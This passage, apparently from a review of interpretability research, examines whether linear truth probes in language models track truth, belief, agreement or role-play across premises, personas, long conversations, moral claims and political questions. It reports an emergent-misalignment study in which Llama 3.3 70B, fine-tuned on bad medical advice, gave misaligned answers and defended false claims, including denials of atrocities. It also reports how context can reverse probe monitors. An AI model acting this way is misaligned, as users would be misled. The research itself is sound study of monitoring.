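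Schouten and colleagues also tested whether Llama-2-13B uses the truth direction when it draws an inference. They took premises that the prompt called correct and shifted their activations along this direction towards "false", by the distance between the average true and false activations. Scores fell by at most about ten percentage points for targets that the premises supported, and rose for targets that they contradicted. If the shift had merely spilled over from one sentence to the next, both should have fallen. The result is therefore decent evidence that a premise's position along this direction affects how the model represents what follows from it. The effect is small, though, and it was smaller with logistic regression than with the mass-mean direction, even though logistic regression gave the most accurate probes on this data in the 7-billion-parameter model.

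Training also affects whether a model accepts a premise because the prompt calls it correct, or ignores that comment and relies on its own assessment of the premise. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B leaned more towards accepting the comment than the base version did. Chat models, which people most want to monitor, may therefore be more inclined to represent a user's assertions as true.

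Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts also transferred to checking answers against a passage in the prompt and summaries against a news article. They point out that an answer can be faithful to a passage and still be factually wrong, because the passage itself may be false.

### Characters from the past

In role-play, a model imitates a character instead of accepting a stated premise. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* covers ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, a language model wrote 120 falsehoods that the character would have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin's accepted falsehoods include the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Because both sets are false, a probe for real-world truth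 should score them alike, while a probe for the character's beliefs should separate them.

The probes were logistic regressions trained on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements. The researchers put each test statement in the user's turn, so the probe reads a claim made to the character, not one made by it. (Putting the statements in the model's own turn did not change the results much.) They then rescaled the scores:

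calibrated score = (s − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

On this scale the average false fact scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

The researchers induced the characters in several ways. The simplest was a system prompt. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 questions answered in character. Character training went further by training the model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character's voice and outlook, and then training it on the character's reflections about itself.

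They compared these models with a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. After training on bad medical advice, Llama 3.3 70B gave misaligned answers to 6 percent of open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, compared with none before. For this model, the probe result in the table covers falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise their perpetrators. The two behavioural rates come from a wider set of 390 false claims in 13 categories, ranging from these to errors about ordinary facts.

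| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Movement of falsehoods towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed what the model said far more than it changed the probe's scores. The model identified itself as the character in 98 percent of answers, but after fine-tuning the probe scored falsehoods the character would accept at 0.43 on the calibrated scale, compared with 0.86 for truths from the same era. A model fine-tuned as a medieval astronomer would presumably say that the Sun orbits the Earth, while the probe would still score that sentence closer to the falsehoods than to the truths.

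The scores did shift a little toward the character's beliefs. Under every method, including a system prompt, falsehoods that the character would accept lost less of their score than those it would reject. Much of this effect was not specific to the character. When the prompt included 32 biographical questions and answers, the gap between the two sets of falsehoods grew by 0.88 on the probe's raw scale. It still grew by 0.67 when the biographical details came from other characters, and by about 0.35 when the prompt used neutral facts from an encyclopedia instead.

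The model seems to represent what people in a given era believed, but along a different direction from truth. A new probe trained to separate the accepted falsehoods from the rejected ones was 95.2 percent accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. Ying and colleagues showed that plain cosines can be misleading, but the truth probe also gave the two sets similar scores when the model was playing no character, so it was not simply detecting what people of the era believed.

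Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so a probe fitted to the original model may be inaccurate on the fine-tuned one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model, using the same simple facts. At layer 56, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.82 after persona fine-tuning and 0.40 after character training, and was 0.58 after emergent misalignment.

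The conclusion about emergent misalignment holds with either probe. The movement was even larger with the original probe, rising from 0.29 to 0.48 for statements that deny atrocities. The result for character training is much less certain. The paper first describes 0.124 as the movement of accepted falsehoods, but later as the gap that opened between accepted and rejected falsehoods at layer 30. At that layer of the original model, probes trained on plain text did no better than chance on statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probes did work in chat format, the gap was 0.201 with the fresh probes and only 0.04 with the original one. It was 0.39 when the original direction was kept but the true and false averages were recomputed on the trained model. These figures all have the same sign, but they vary too much to show how far the model's representation moved.

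The behavioural checks adapt those that Slocum and colleagues used for implanted facts. In one, the researchers put a false claim in the model's own earlier reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. Models with persona fine-tuning defended 65 percent of the truths their character would accept but only 14 percent of the falsehoods it would accept, and they often retracted a falsehood without dropping the character. This would be odd if the models held their Victorian character's beliefs, and it agrees with the low probe scores. The two measures also agree weakly on individual statements. Falsehoods with probe scores one standard deviation above the mean were defended 27 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for those one standard deviation below it.

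The totals overstate how informative the model's behaviour is in the case of emergent misalignment. The model defended false claims at high rates in every category tested, including ordinary facts, whose probe scores had moved by only 0.01. It seems to have become more likely to defend false claims in general, so its defence of false claims about atrocities cannot confirm what the probe detected there. The probe result still needs an explanation, because scores moved much less in a control model trained on the same number of in-character examples. The researchers suggest that role-play selects a character the model can already imitate, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

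### Conversations that reverse the score

These results make role-play look shallow, but a long conversation can have a much stronger effect than a persona prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked probe scores turn by turn in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", appended each possible answer, and read the activation over "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression φ trained on general questions then gave a margin for each question:

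margin = φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)

They added up the margins over a set of questions. A positive total means the probe favours the factual answers, and a negative total means it favours the others.

After the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model answered two questions wrongly, the first version of the probe reversed, giving a negative margin on new questions. The probe may have been detecting the expected answer rather than the true one, a familiar problem, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained it with opposite-day examples labelled by the real facts. Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar remedy against compliance.

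The retrained probe still reversed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two scripts to Gemma as if it had written the replies. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, energy centres in some Indian traditions, and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same on general questions but became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation. A conversation about consciousness that Gemma generated itself had a similar effect.

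The model's own answers changed in the same way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness script | Correct after the chakra script |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra questions are the clearer case, since "correct" is harder to define for questions about a model's consciousness.

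Several variations suggest that the role matters more than the subject. When the script had two models argue for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the scores, and a story about a conscious model named Gemma changed them only somewhat. In both cases the user had asked for a story, so the pretence was explicit. After the chakra script, the researchers added one exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin moved back towards the factual answers but did not fully recover.

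Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is role-playing and has not fundamentally changed its beliefs. The speed of the reversals supports this conclusion, since a settled belief should not reverse with every turn of an argument. But their evidence comes from a small number of conversations. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

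### A failing probe or a changed model

There are two ways to read a score that moves with the context. The probe may have failed, because the context changed something it mistakes for truth. Or the probe may be working, and the model now accepts what it previously rejected. A rise in the score of "The Sun orbits the Earth" is compatible with both, but other measurements in the same context would distinguish them:

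| Test | If the probe has failed | If the model accepts the claim in this context |
|---|---|---|
| Score "Paris is in France" | its score may change too | its score stays high |
| Replace the context with unrelated text of the same length | the score of the original sentence may still rise | the rise disappears |
| Score a consequence, such as "The Earth stands still" | no reliable change | its score rises |
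| Ask why planets sometimes seem to move backwards | the model gives the modern explanation | the model answers with Ptolemy's epicycles |

Schouten and colleagues' probes at least partly pass the test of consequences, because their targets follow from the premises without repeating them. But the same probes do badly with unrelated text. Their scores therefore reflect both a real response to the premises and a good deal of error, so both readings are partly right.

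Lampinen and colleagues' general questions pass the first test, so the conversation did not simply disable the probe. Their steering experiment is harder to reconcile with a probe that works. They fitted another direction to activations just before the answer, to predict whether "Yes" was correct. Pushing activations along this direction made the model answer "Yes" more often when there was no conversation, but "No" more often on the chakra questions after the chakra script. The direction therefore does not have the same meaning in both contexts. However, its effect hardly changed on the consciousness questions. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about the probe, because it used activations from an earlier token than the probe did.

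The truth direction can also turn as the context changes. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the angle between truth directions with and without added text in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle ones, but never the same. Text that contradicted what a model had learned turned the direction further than text that agreed with it. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory text turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of irrelevant text did. They found each direction by comparing a prompt that tells the model to support a statement with one that tells it to refute it, so some of the turning may concern the instruction and not truth. Even so, a probe with a fixed direction could give a lower score only because the truth direction has turned.

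Refitting the probe in each new context can itself create reversals. In Jayabahu's game, where a model should tell an ally the truth and lie to a rival, Llama-3.1-8B was tested with 15 system prompts. A probe fitted to truthful replies under one prompt and kept fixed had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. Probes refitted to the truthful replies under each prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on new truthful replies, but on the same lies the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080. Neither method is always better. When the model had to work out the secret value from a comparison instead of reading it in the prompt, directions carried over from the simpler game fell as low as 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000. A reversal that appears with only one of the two probes is therefore weak evidence that the model's beliefs have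 changed.

Even if a claim passes all four tests, the model may accept it only within the role. A model playing the astronomer well would still place Paris in France, reason correctly from a motionless Earth and explain the planets with epicycles. To distinguish role-play from a change of belief, researchers have to take the model out of the role, for example by challenging the claim or asking the model to review what it has said. The retractions by the persona-trained models and the partial recovery after the chakra script both suggest that much of the acceptance was temporary. In the chakra case, however, the margin on general questions shrank after the review, although the model still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly. Probe scores can therefore change even when the model's answers stay almost the same.

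## Moral claims

To train or test a probe on "Stealing is wrong", someone has to decide what it means to label the sentence "true". Philosophers disagree about whether it states anything that could be true. Cognitivists hold that moral sentences express beliefs, which can be true or false just as beliefs about cities can. Expressivists hold that they mainly express attitudes, so "Stealing is wrong" is more like a frown at stealing than a report about it.

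If moral claims can be true or false, as cognitivists hold, a model could represent their truth as it does other truths, and a probe whose direction is general enough could classify them without retraining. If they express attitudes instead, as expressivists hold, there is no moral fact for the probe to detect. A high score for "Stealing is wrong" would then have to come from something else that moral claims share with true factual claims, such as wide agreement. A probing experiment can't decide between the two views. People say "It's true that stealing is wrong" whatever their philosophy, and many expressivists accept this way of talking, so a model trained on human text might represent popular moral claims as true even if expressivism is correct. And a cognitivist can accept that a particular model has learned only what people approve of.

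In practice, researchers use agreement as the label. A moral statement counts as true if nearly everyone in the group that supplied the labels would accept it. Even then, at least three properties are easy to confuse. Suppose that Dan found a wallet and kept it:

| Sentence | True? | Do people approve of the act described? | Is the wording approving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan kept the wallet. | yes | no | neutral |
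| Dan returned the wallet. | no | yes | neutral |
| It was splendid of Dan to keep the wallet. | no, by common agreement | no | yes |
| It was wrong of Dan to keep the wallet. | yes, by common agreement | no | no |

Each of the first three sentences has only one of three properties: the first is true, the second describes something people approve of, and the third uses approving words. The fourth is a true moral claim about a bad act, written in disapproving words. A truth probe should give it a high score, while a probe for anything good or pleasant should give it a low one.

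### The ethical statements in the transfer experiments

Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well between ethical statements and four other types of statement, which is the main evidence that factual truth directions extend to morality. The ethical statements are 4,000 short scenarios from the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 scenarios introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). For this part, crowd workers wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. The benchmark avoids divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

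The label therefore records whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. It does not record whether the narrator did anything admirable (one of the acceptable scenarios is "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") or whether the events happened. Ying and colleagues give "I told the jury the correct information" as an example of an ethical truth, but neither the jury nor the narrator existed, so nothing makes this report true in the way that geography makes a statement about a city true.

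Crowd workers' labels can also be poor. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), academic philosophers checked 100 prompts from each of the benchmark's three parts based on moral theories. They found that someone could answer 18 percent of the prompts on duties just by knowing what is physically impossible. They did not relabel the commonsense part, where the cases are more clear-cut.

Researchers have to add a verdict to a scenario to turn it into a claim that can be true or false. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) follows "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat" with the claim "What I did was clearly wrong." Ying and colleagues' appendix describes a similar format, in which the user's turn states the act, the model's turn reads "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong.", and the probe uses only activations from the model's turn. According to this description,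 the probe scores a verdict, although the paper's main text presents the reports themselves as the ethical truths.

How to interpret the transfer depends on how acts and verdicts are paired, which neither description specifies. If every act appears with both verdicts, and the label records whether the verdict is right, then good and bad acts each have as many true verdicts as false ones. A probe that detected only whether the act is good would have an AUROC of 0.5, and so would one that detected only the word "not". In that case, good transfer would mean that the factual direction separates verdicts people accept from those they reject.

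The result is much weaker if each act appears only with its correct verdict and the label records whether the act is acceptable. Every "true" item would then end with "This is not wrong." and every "false" one with "This is wrong.", so a probe could separate them by the goodness of the act or by the verdict's wording. The word "wrong" is a particular problem because it also means "incorrect", so a probe trained on facts might give "This is wrong." a low score without responding to morality.

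Even the better pairing would cover only cases people agree on, so a probe that detects common opinion would also pass this test. Bao and colleagues concede that even their factual probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truths.

### A shared signal for good and true

Another possible explanation of the transfer is that models have a broad signal for what is good or acceptable, which both factual and ethical probes detect. Paris being in France is neither good nor bad, so for city statements the signal would have to reflect whether the statement is acceptable to say. Von Klinski and colleagues' results already suggested this, because most of their probes ranked wrong answers that followed instructions above right answers that didn't.

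In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) looked for such a signal by starting from values. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, to support or oppose 175 value statements, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, a statement's position along this direction correlated with the model's choice at 0.892. They then had the model judge statements about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b", and derived a truth direction from those activations. The alphabet statements' positions along the two directions correlated at 0.995.

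That correlation could be high even if the two directions differ a good deal. If the true and false statements form two tight groups, any two directions that separate the groups will give a correlation near 1. Still, the first direction came from value judgements alone, without any truth labels, and it separated true from false statements about the alphabet.

The direction may do so because it represents agreement. The model was forming a judgement in both tasks, and supporting a policy and confirming a fact are both ways of agreeing. Lu, Song and Wang call the factual side of their direction "assent", and their steering experiments fit that name better than "truth". When they pushed activations towards the wrong answer to a factual question, the model often gave that answer and invented reasons for it. For example, it justified placing "ice" before "house" in alphabetical order by stating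 that "i" comes before "h". But agreement does not explain everything, since the same direction also moved the model's choices between positive and negative words in a neutral context. It had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, compared moral judgements with other kinds of evaluation in 14 open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only a few words:

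| Kind of pair | Number | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Other norms: prudence, manners, taste, evidence | 107 | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain | The harvest after a season of severe drought |

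Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept these 227. They then added "is" or "is morally" to each phrase and had the models complete the sentence. The score was the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 negative words.

Liga and colleagues computed a direction for a model's stance by averaging the difference in activations between the better and worse versions of pairs about non-moral norms. They then tested it on held-out pairs by adding it to the activation at the prompt's last token. In all 14 models, this made the verdicts on moral, normative and descriptive phrases more favourable, raising the score by 40 to 240 percent of the usual gap between the two versions of a pair. A direction computed from moral pairs alone was similar to the first, with a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94.

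The result was similar for the models' attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Liga and colleagues had selected ten heads in each model that strongly affected moral answers. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the effect in moral judgements as in other normative ones. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it.

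They also tested 400 scenarios from ETHICS, the source of Ying and colleagues' ethical statements. Disabling the ten heads removed a median of 37 to 39 percent of the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads. The models therefore separate the two kinds of scenario partly with components they also use to evaluate manners and harvests.

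This makes a shared good-bad signal more plausible, but the study did not include a truth probe. Its pairs about evidence contrast careful with careless reasoning, not true with false statements, so it doesn't show that the stance direction overlaps with the factual truth direction. The shared direction may also be tied to producing evaluative words. When the models instead chose between two moral options labelled A and B, only 6 of the 14 showed a larger effect from disabling the ten heads than from disabling any of the random sets.

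The models also represent which kind of norm applies. When they completed "is a matter of" after a phrase, the most likely of the five standards matched the annotators' choice for 81 to 92 percent of prompts. In eight of the models, the researchers could fit the tool needed to find a direction for moral words. Removing or exchanging this direction weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight, and affected other pairs less or not at all. Moral judgement in these models therefore involves more than a general sense of good and bad, but the researchers could isolate only a small contribution that is specifically moral.

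### Directions that transfer without their thresholds

A direction can carry moral information without separating right from wrong. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on three models from the Allen Institute for AI, one for each of the six categories in Moral Foundations Theory. This psychological theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each category had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 of them for training. Each pair had one sentence with moral content and one neutral sentence on the same topic.

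The probes classified new sentences nearly perfectly, and their six directions were distinct but overlapped. At the stable layers of the main model, their average cosine similarity was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for probes built the same way for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. The overlap therefore isn't a side effect of the method, but it may reflect emotional charge instead of morality. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate the two, a comparison of emotional but non-moral sentences with neutral ones.

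The next test used 300 dilemmas in which two of the concerns conflict, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The directions transferred well. In every category, the dilemma scored higher than its neutral partner in more than 95 percent of pairs. The thresholds did not transfer well because scores shifted between plain sentences and stories. For authority and loyalty, the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by less than 0.2, which means a balanced accuracy below 0.6.

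The probe transfers well at detecting whether a text has moral content. A high score for the nurse's story does not mean that the nurse was right, since the probe should also give a high score to a story about a nurse who follows protocol. The failure of the thresholds matters for truth probes too, because dilemmas have no agreed labels that could be used to reset the thresholds.

### Harmful and safe statements without labels

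Methods that need no labels seem to avoid this problem. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied Contrast-Consistent Search to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One pair contrasts "Women are too emotional to lead" with "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Each statement appears twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the probe scores each version between 0 and 1.

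Sadiekh and colleagues used two main datasets. One has 622 pairs, some rephrasings and some negations. The other has 1,250 statements, in pairs that differ only by the word "not". That word appears in 52.8 percent of the harmful statements and 47.5 percent of the safe ones, so a probe that detected only "not" would do hardly better than chance. Balancing the word this way is a sensible precaution, since Levinstein and Herrmann had found that Contrast-Consistent Search learned to detect only "not".

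Accuracy depended heavily on the model and the layer. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28 percent of layers separated harmful from safe statements with 0.75 accuracy or better, compared with 1.6 percent of layers in smaller models. Models trained to follow instructions or detect harm tended to do better.

The researchers also measured how far each probe contradicts itself:

CI = p(safe, yes) · p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) · p(harmful, no)

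This contradiction index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. For example, the index is about 0.20 if the scores for "yes" are 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and the scores for "no" are 0.08 and 0.86. As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models this changed the index by 0.322 on average, while switching between the two main datasets changed it by only 0.073. The probes were therefore responding to how "not" changes a statement's meaning.

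But the index would also be 0.20 if the safe and harmful statements swapped scores, so a probe that consistently accepted the stereotypes would look as coherent as one that rejected them. The control can't separate truth from harm either, because removing "not" changes a statement's truth, harmfulness and social acceptability together. Most of the harmful statements are also false, and most educated people reject them. Testing which property the probe tracks would require false but harmless statements, such as "Reading to children makes them taller", and true ones that are harmful to spread, such as a working recipe for a poison.

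### Varying truth, approval and wording separately

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, come closest to a design that could settle what these probes detect. They took 17 sentences describing acts from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. Human ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05. For Qwen2.5-7B the correlation was 0.46, mainly because the model gave lower grammar ratings to sentences about immoral acts. It rated "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.77 for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no errors.

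The confusion also appeared in the activations, where the sentences' positions along a moral direction and a grammar direction had a correlation of 0.75 at one layer. Most of the closed models did not confuse grammar with morality, but in many models morality also affected estimates of an object's price. The correlation means that a direction found by contrasting good and bad grammar can partly respond to good and bad deeds. The same could happen to a truth direction, but Cho, Li and Leshinskaya did not vary whether the sentences were true.

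A small set of sentences shows how an experiment could do so:

| Act | Moral word | True by common agreement | False by common agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | right | It was right to return the wallet. | It was not right to return the wallet. |
| good | wrong | It was not wrong to return the wallet. | It was wrong to return the wallet. |
| bad | right | It was not right to keep the wallet. | It was right to keep the wallet. |
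| bad | wrong | It was wrong to keep the wallet. | It was not wrong to keep the wallet. |

Good acts, favourable verdicts (whether worded as "right" or "not wrong"), the word "right" and the word "not" each appear equally often in the true and false columns. A probe that detected only one of these would have an AUROC of 0.5, while a probe that detected accepted moral claims would have an AUROC of 1. The probe would first have to pass a test on negated facts, because otherwise a failure here might only reflect the known difficulty with "not". Changing the background story would test the probe further. For example, if the wallet was Dan's own, "It was wrong to keep the wallet" becomes false with the same wording.

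No published study seems to have run the full experiment with a recall-trained probe. Ying and colleagues' format would be equivalent to the two rows with "wrong" if each act came with both verdicts. Even a perfect score on all four rows would not show whether the probe tracks moral truth or agreement, because the columns record what people agree on. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection also applies, since nobody could reliably label true moral claims that most people reject.

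## Opinions and politically contested claims

Researchers can label "Stealing is wrong" as true because almost everyone accepts it, but they cannot use agreement to label politically divisive claims. Some of these claims have a known answer that one side rejects, others have no known answer, and others express what people want.

| Kind of statement | Example | What could serve as its label |
|---|---|---|
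| A settled but politically disputed fact | Human activity is warming the climate. | Expert consensus |
| An open factual question | Raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour would increase unemployment. | The balance of expert opinion, if there is one |
| A matter of taste or policy | The state should abolish the death penalty. | Endorsement by a named group |
| A claim whose truth the model could not know | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. | "Neither true nor false" |

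Expert consensus is the most reliable of these labels, though a probe that matches it may be detecting expert opinion instead of truth. Labeling by endorsement would make the sentence about the death penalty "true" for one group and "false" for another, so it does not measure truth. The dispute over whether policy claims can be true is much the same as the one over moral claims. Neither place in the last example exists, so nothing in a model's training could be evidence for or against the claim.

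The model's default answer could in principle be used to label all four kinds. It is the natural choice for a probe of beliefs, but it may be least stable where other labels are hardest to find. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) measured how stable models' answers were on a different question, whether an automated checker could verify a given condition. When a template reworded borderline conditions without changing their meaning, Anthropic's Opus changed its label 33 percent of the time and GPT-4o 44 percent. The rates were 5 and 7 percent on conditions that a panel of models had labelled unanimously.

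A chat model's default answer to a political question may also be something it learned to say. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave, is shallow and leaves partisan structure inside the model intact. If the default answer is the label, a probe that detected only what the model was about to say would match it perfectly, so a good score could not show that the probe detects a belief.

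### Truth probes under political personas

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, ran the most direct test so far of whether probes trained on plain facts work on contested claims. They trained probes on uncontroversial statements, with the model playing no persona, and applied them to contested statements while the model played a liberal or a conservative. Their main model was the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

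The truth dataset has 9,192 statements in pairs that differ by one detail. In one pair, the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* is described as science fiction in one statement and as a romantic comedy in the other. OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini wrote the statements from Wikipedia articles, after a screening step removed politically or socially controversial subjects. A second dataset has 8,000 first-person actions. Half are morally acceptable, such as truthfully telling a supervisor that one is sick, and half are unacceptable, such as falsely claiming to be sick. The researchers held out 1,840 statements and 400 actions for testing.

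They built three kinds of classifier for truth and three for morality. One is a logistic regression on the whole activation. Another uses eight features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few active features from a large dictionary. The third combines the model's representations of hand-picked words, such as "true" and "accurate" versus "false" and "mistaken", and training sets only the weight of each word, so this classifier is less likely to pick up incidental wording in the training statements. All read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies.

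The contested material is 360 claims on 12 topics, including election integrity, climate change and Covid-19, and 300 actions on 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. In each set, liberals are expected to endorse half of the positions and conservatives the other half. These expectations came from GPT-5-mini and are guesses about who agrees with a claim, not about whether it is true. The personas came from a one-sentence system prompt, either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican".

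With no system prompt, the truth classifiers were 94 to 99 percent accurate on the held-out statements, and the morality classifiers were about 99 percent accurate on the held-out actions. On the contested material they favoured liberal positions. For liberal claims, the median probability of "true" was 86 percent with the logistic regression and 68 percent with the autoencoder features, and the morality classifiers rated nearly all liberal actions acceptable. The personas then moved the scores a long way:

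| Contested items | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal claims, median probability of "true" | 98% (logistic regression), 75% (autoencoder) | well below 50% for all three classifiers |
| Conservative claims, probability of "true" | lower for all three | higher for all three, but many claims still rated untrue |
| Conservative actions, median probability of "acceptable" | 3% to 21% | 67% to 97% |

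Llama's own answers followed a similar pattern. The researchers asked it about each claim ten times and had another model, Gemma 4 31B, rate the replies. Without a system prompt, the replies tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. Even with the conservative persona, they rarely denied climate change, which fits the low scores some conservative claims kept under that persona.

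The classifiers still worked under both personas. Accuracy on uncontroversial items stayed high, although the autoencoder truth classifier fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona. Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test on seven more models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using the logistic regression and the word-based classifier. They chose each model's layer by its accuracy on uncontroversial items, so the contested ones could not influence the choice. Their significance test swapped the two persona labels for a whole topic at a time, so that similar statements on one topic did not count as independent evidence. One significant difference, for the logistic regression in Gemma 3 4B on conservative claims, was in the opposite direction to the one expected. In all the models, the gap between personas was near zero in the early layers and appeared 40 to 50 percent of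 the way through the network.

Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that a persona changes how the model's concepts relate to one another, rather than just adding one direction to otherwise fixed activations. They measured these relations with 33 axes, each the average difference between the words in ten pairs of opposites. With no persona, the positions of 9,493 common words on the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), as were words nearer "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79).

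The differences between the two personas' axis relations were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models. They also correlated, at 0.64 on average, with the differences between two simple word models, one trained on liberal and one on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. These differences affected behaviour too. When the researchers pushed activations along one axis and recorded the model's ratings of words on another, each persona's own axis relations predicted the changes in ratings better than the other persona's did.

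The probe results fit this conclusion, but they also fit the simpler one that the classifiers detect the answer the model is about to give. Liberals, conservatives and the default assistant all agree that *2001* is science fiction, so high accuracy on such statements doesn't show whether the classifiers detect truth or the upcoming answer. On contested claims the answers differ, and the scores change with them. The classifiers also use activations from the token where the model prepares its reply, which is where persona effects are largest. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaging activations over the whole text after the system prompt halved the differences in axis relations, although their pattern hardly changed.

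Testing probes on a persona that has to deny ordinary facts helps to separate the two explanations. Von Klinski and colleagues tried this, and most recall-trained probes did badly. On either explanation, one sentence in the system prompt can change a probe's label for a contested claim from "true" to "untrue", so a fixed probe of this kind does not recover the model's default belief when the model is playing a partisan.

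Kozlowski and colleagues warn about simple probes that do not account for how many perspectives a model has learned, but they do not rule out a classifier that works across perspectives.

### Explaining the lean towards liberal claims

One possible explanation for the classifiers' left lean with no persona is that they are right. On climate change and Covid-19, expert consensus often lies closer to the liberal position, so an accurate truth probe would also favour the liberal claims. The dataset cannot test this because its labels record expected endorsement and do not separate settled questions from open ones. A better test would include claims that experts accept but many liberals reject, such as the claim that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing, which most economists believe. A truth probe should rate this claim as true, while a probe for liberal opinion should not.

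Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had already found a similar lean in reward models. A reward model is a language model retrained to score texts, usually so that developers can train a chat model to write replies that score highly. Fulay and colleagues trained three sizes of Pythia, an open model, to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA, science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, and obvious facts written by other language models.

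They then compared the scores of 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. The gap was widest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions, and small or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

Political content in the training data does not seem to cause the lean. Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of the other datasets, and removed it before training. They also trained a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, so style may explain the result for that dataset. Its results on the other three datasets had no clear relation to those of the Pythia models.

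These findings do not apply directly to truthfulness probes, because training a reward model changes the whole network and could create a link between truth and politics, whereas a probe only reads the activations. The baseline in *Persona Perspectives* is important later evidence because its classifiers also read activations, and they lean in the same direction.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left lean follows from the goals of alignment training. This may partly explain the lean in chat models, but it cannot fully explain Fulay and colleagues' result, because their reward models started from base versions of Pythia that had not been trained on human preferences.

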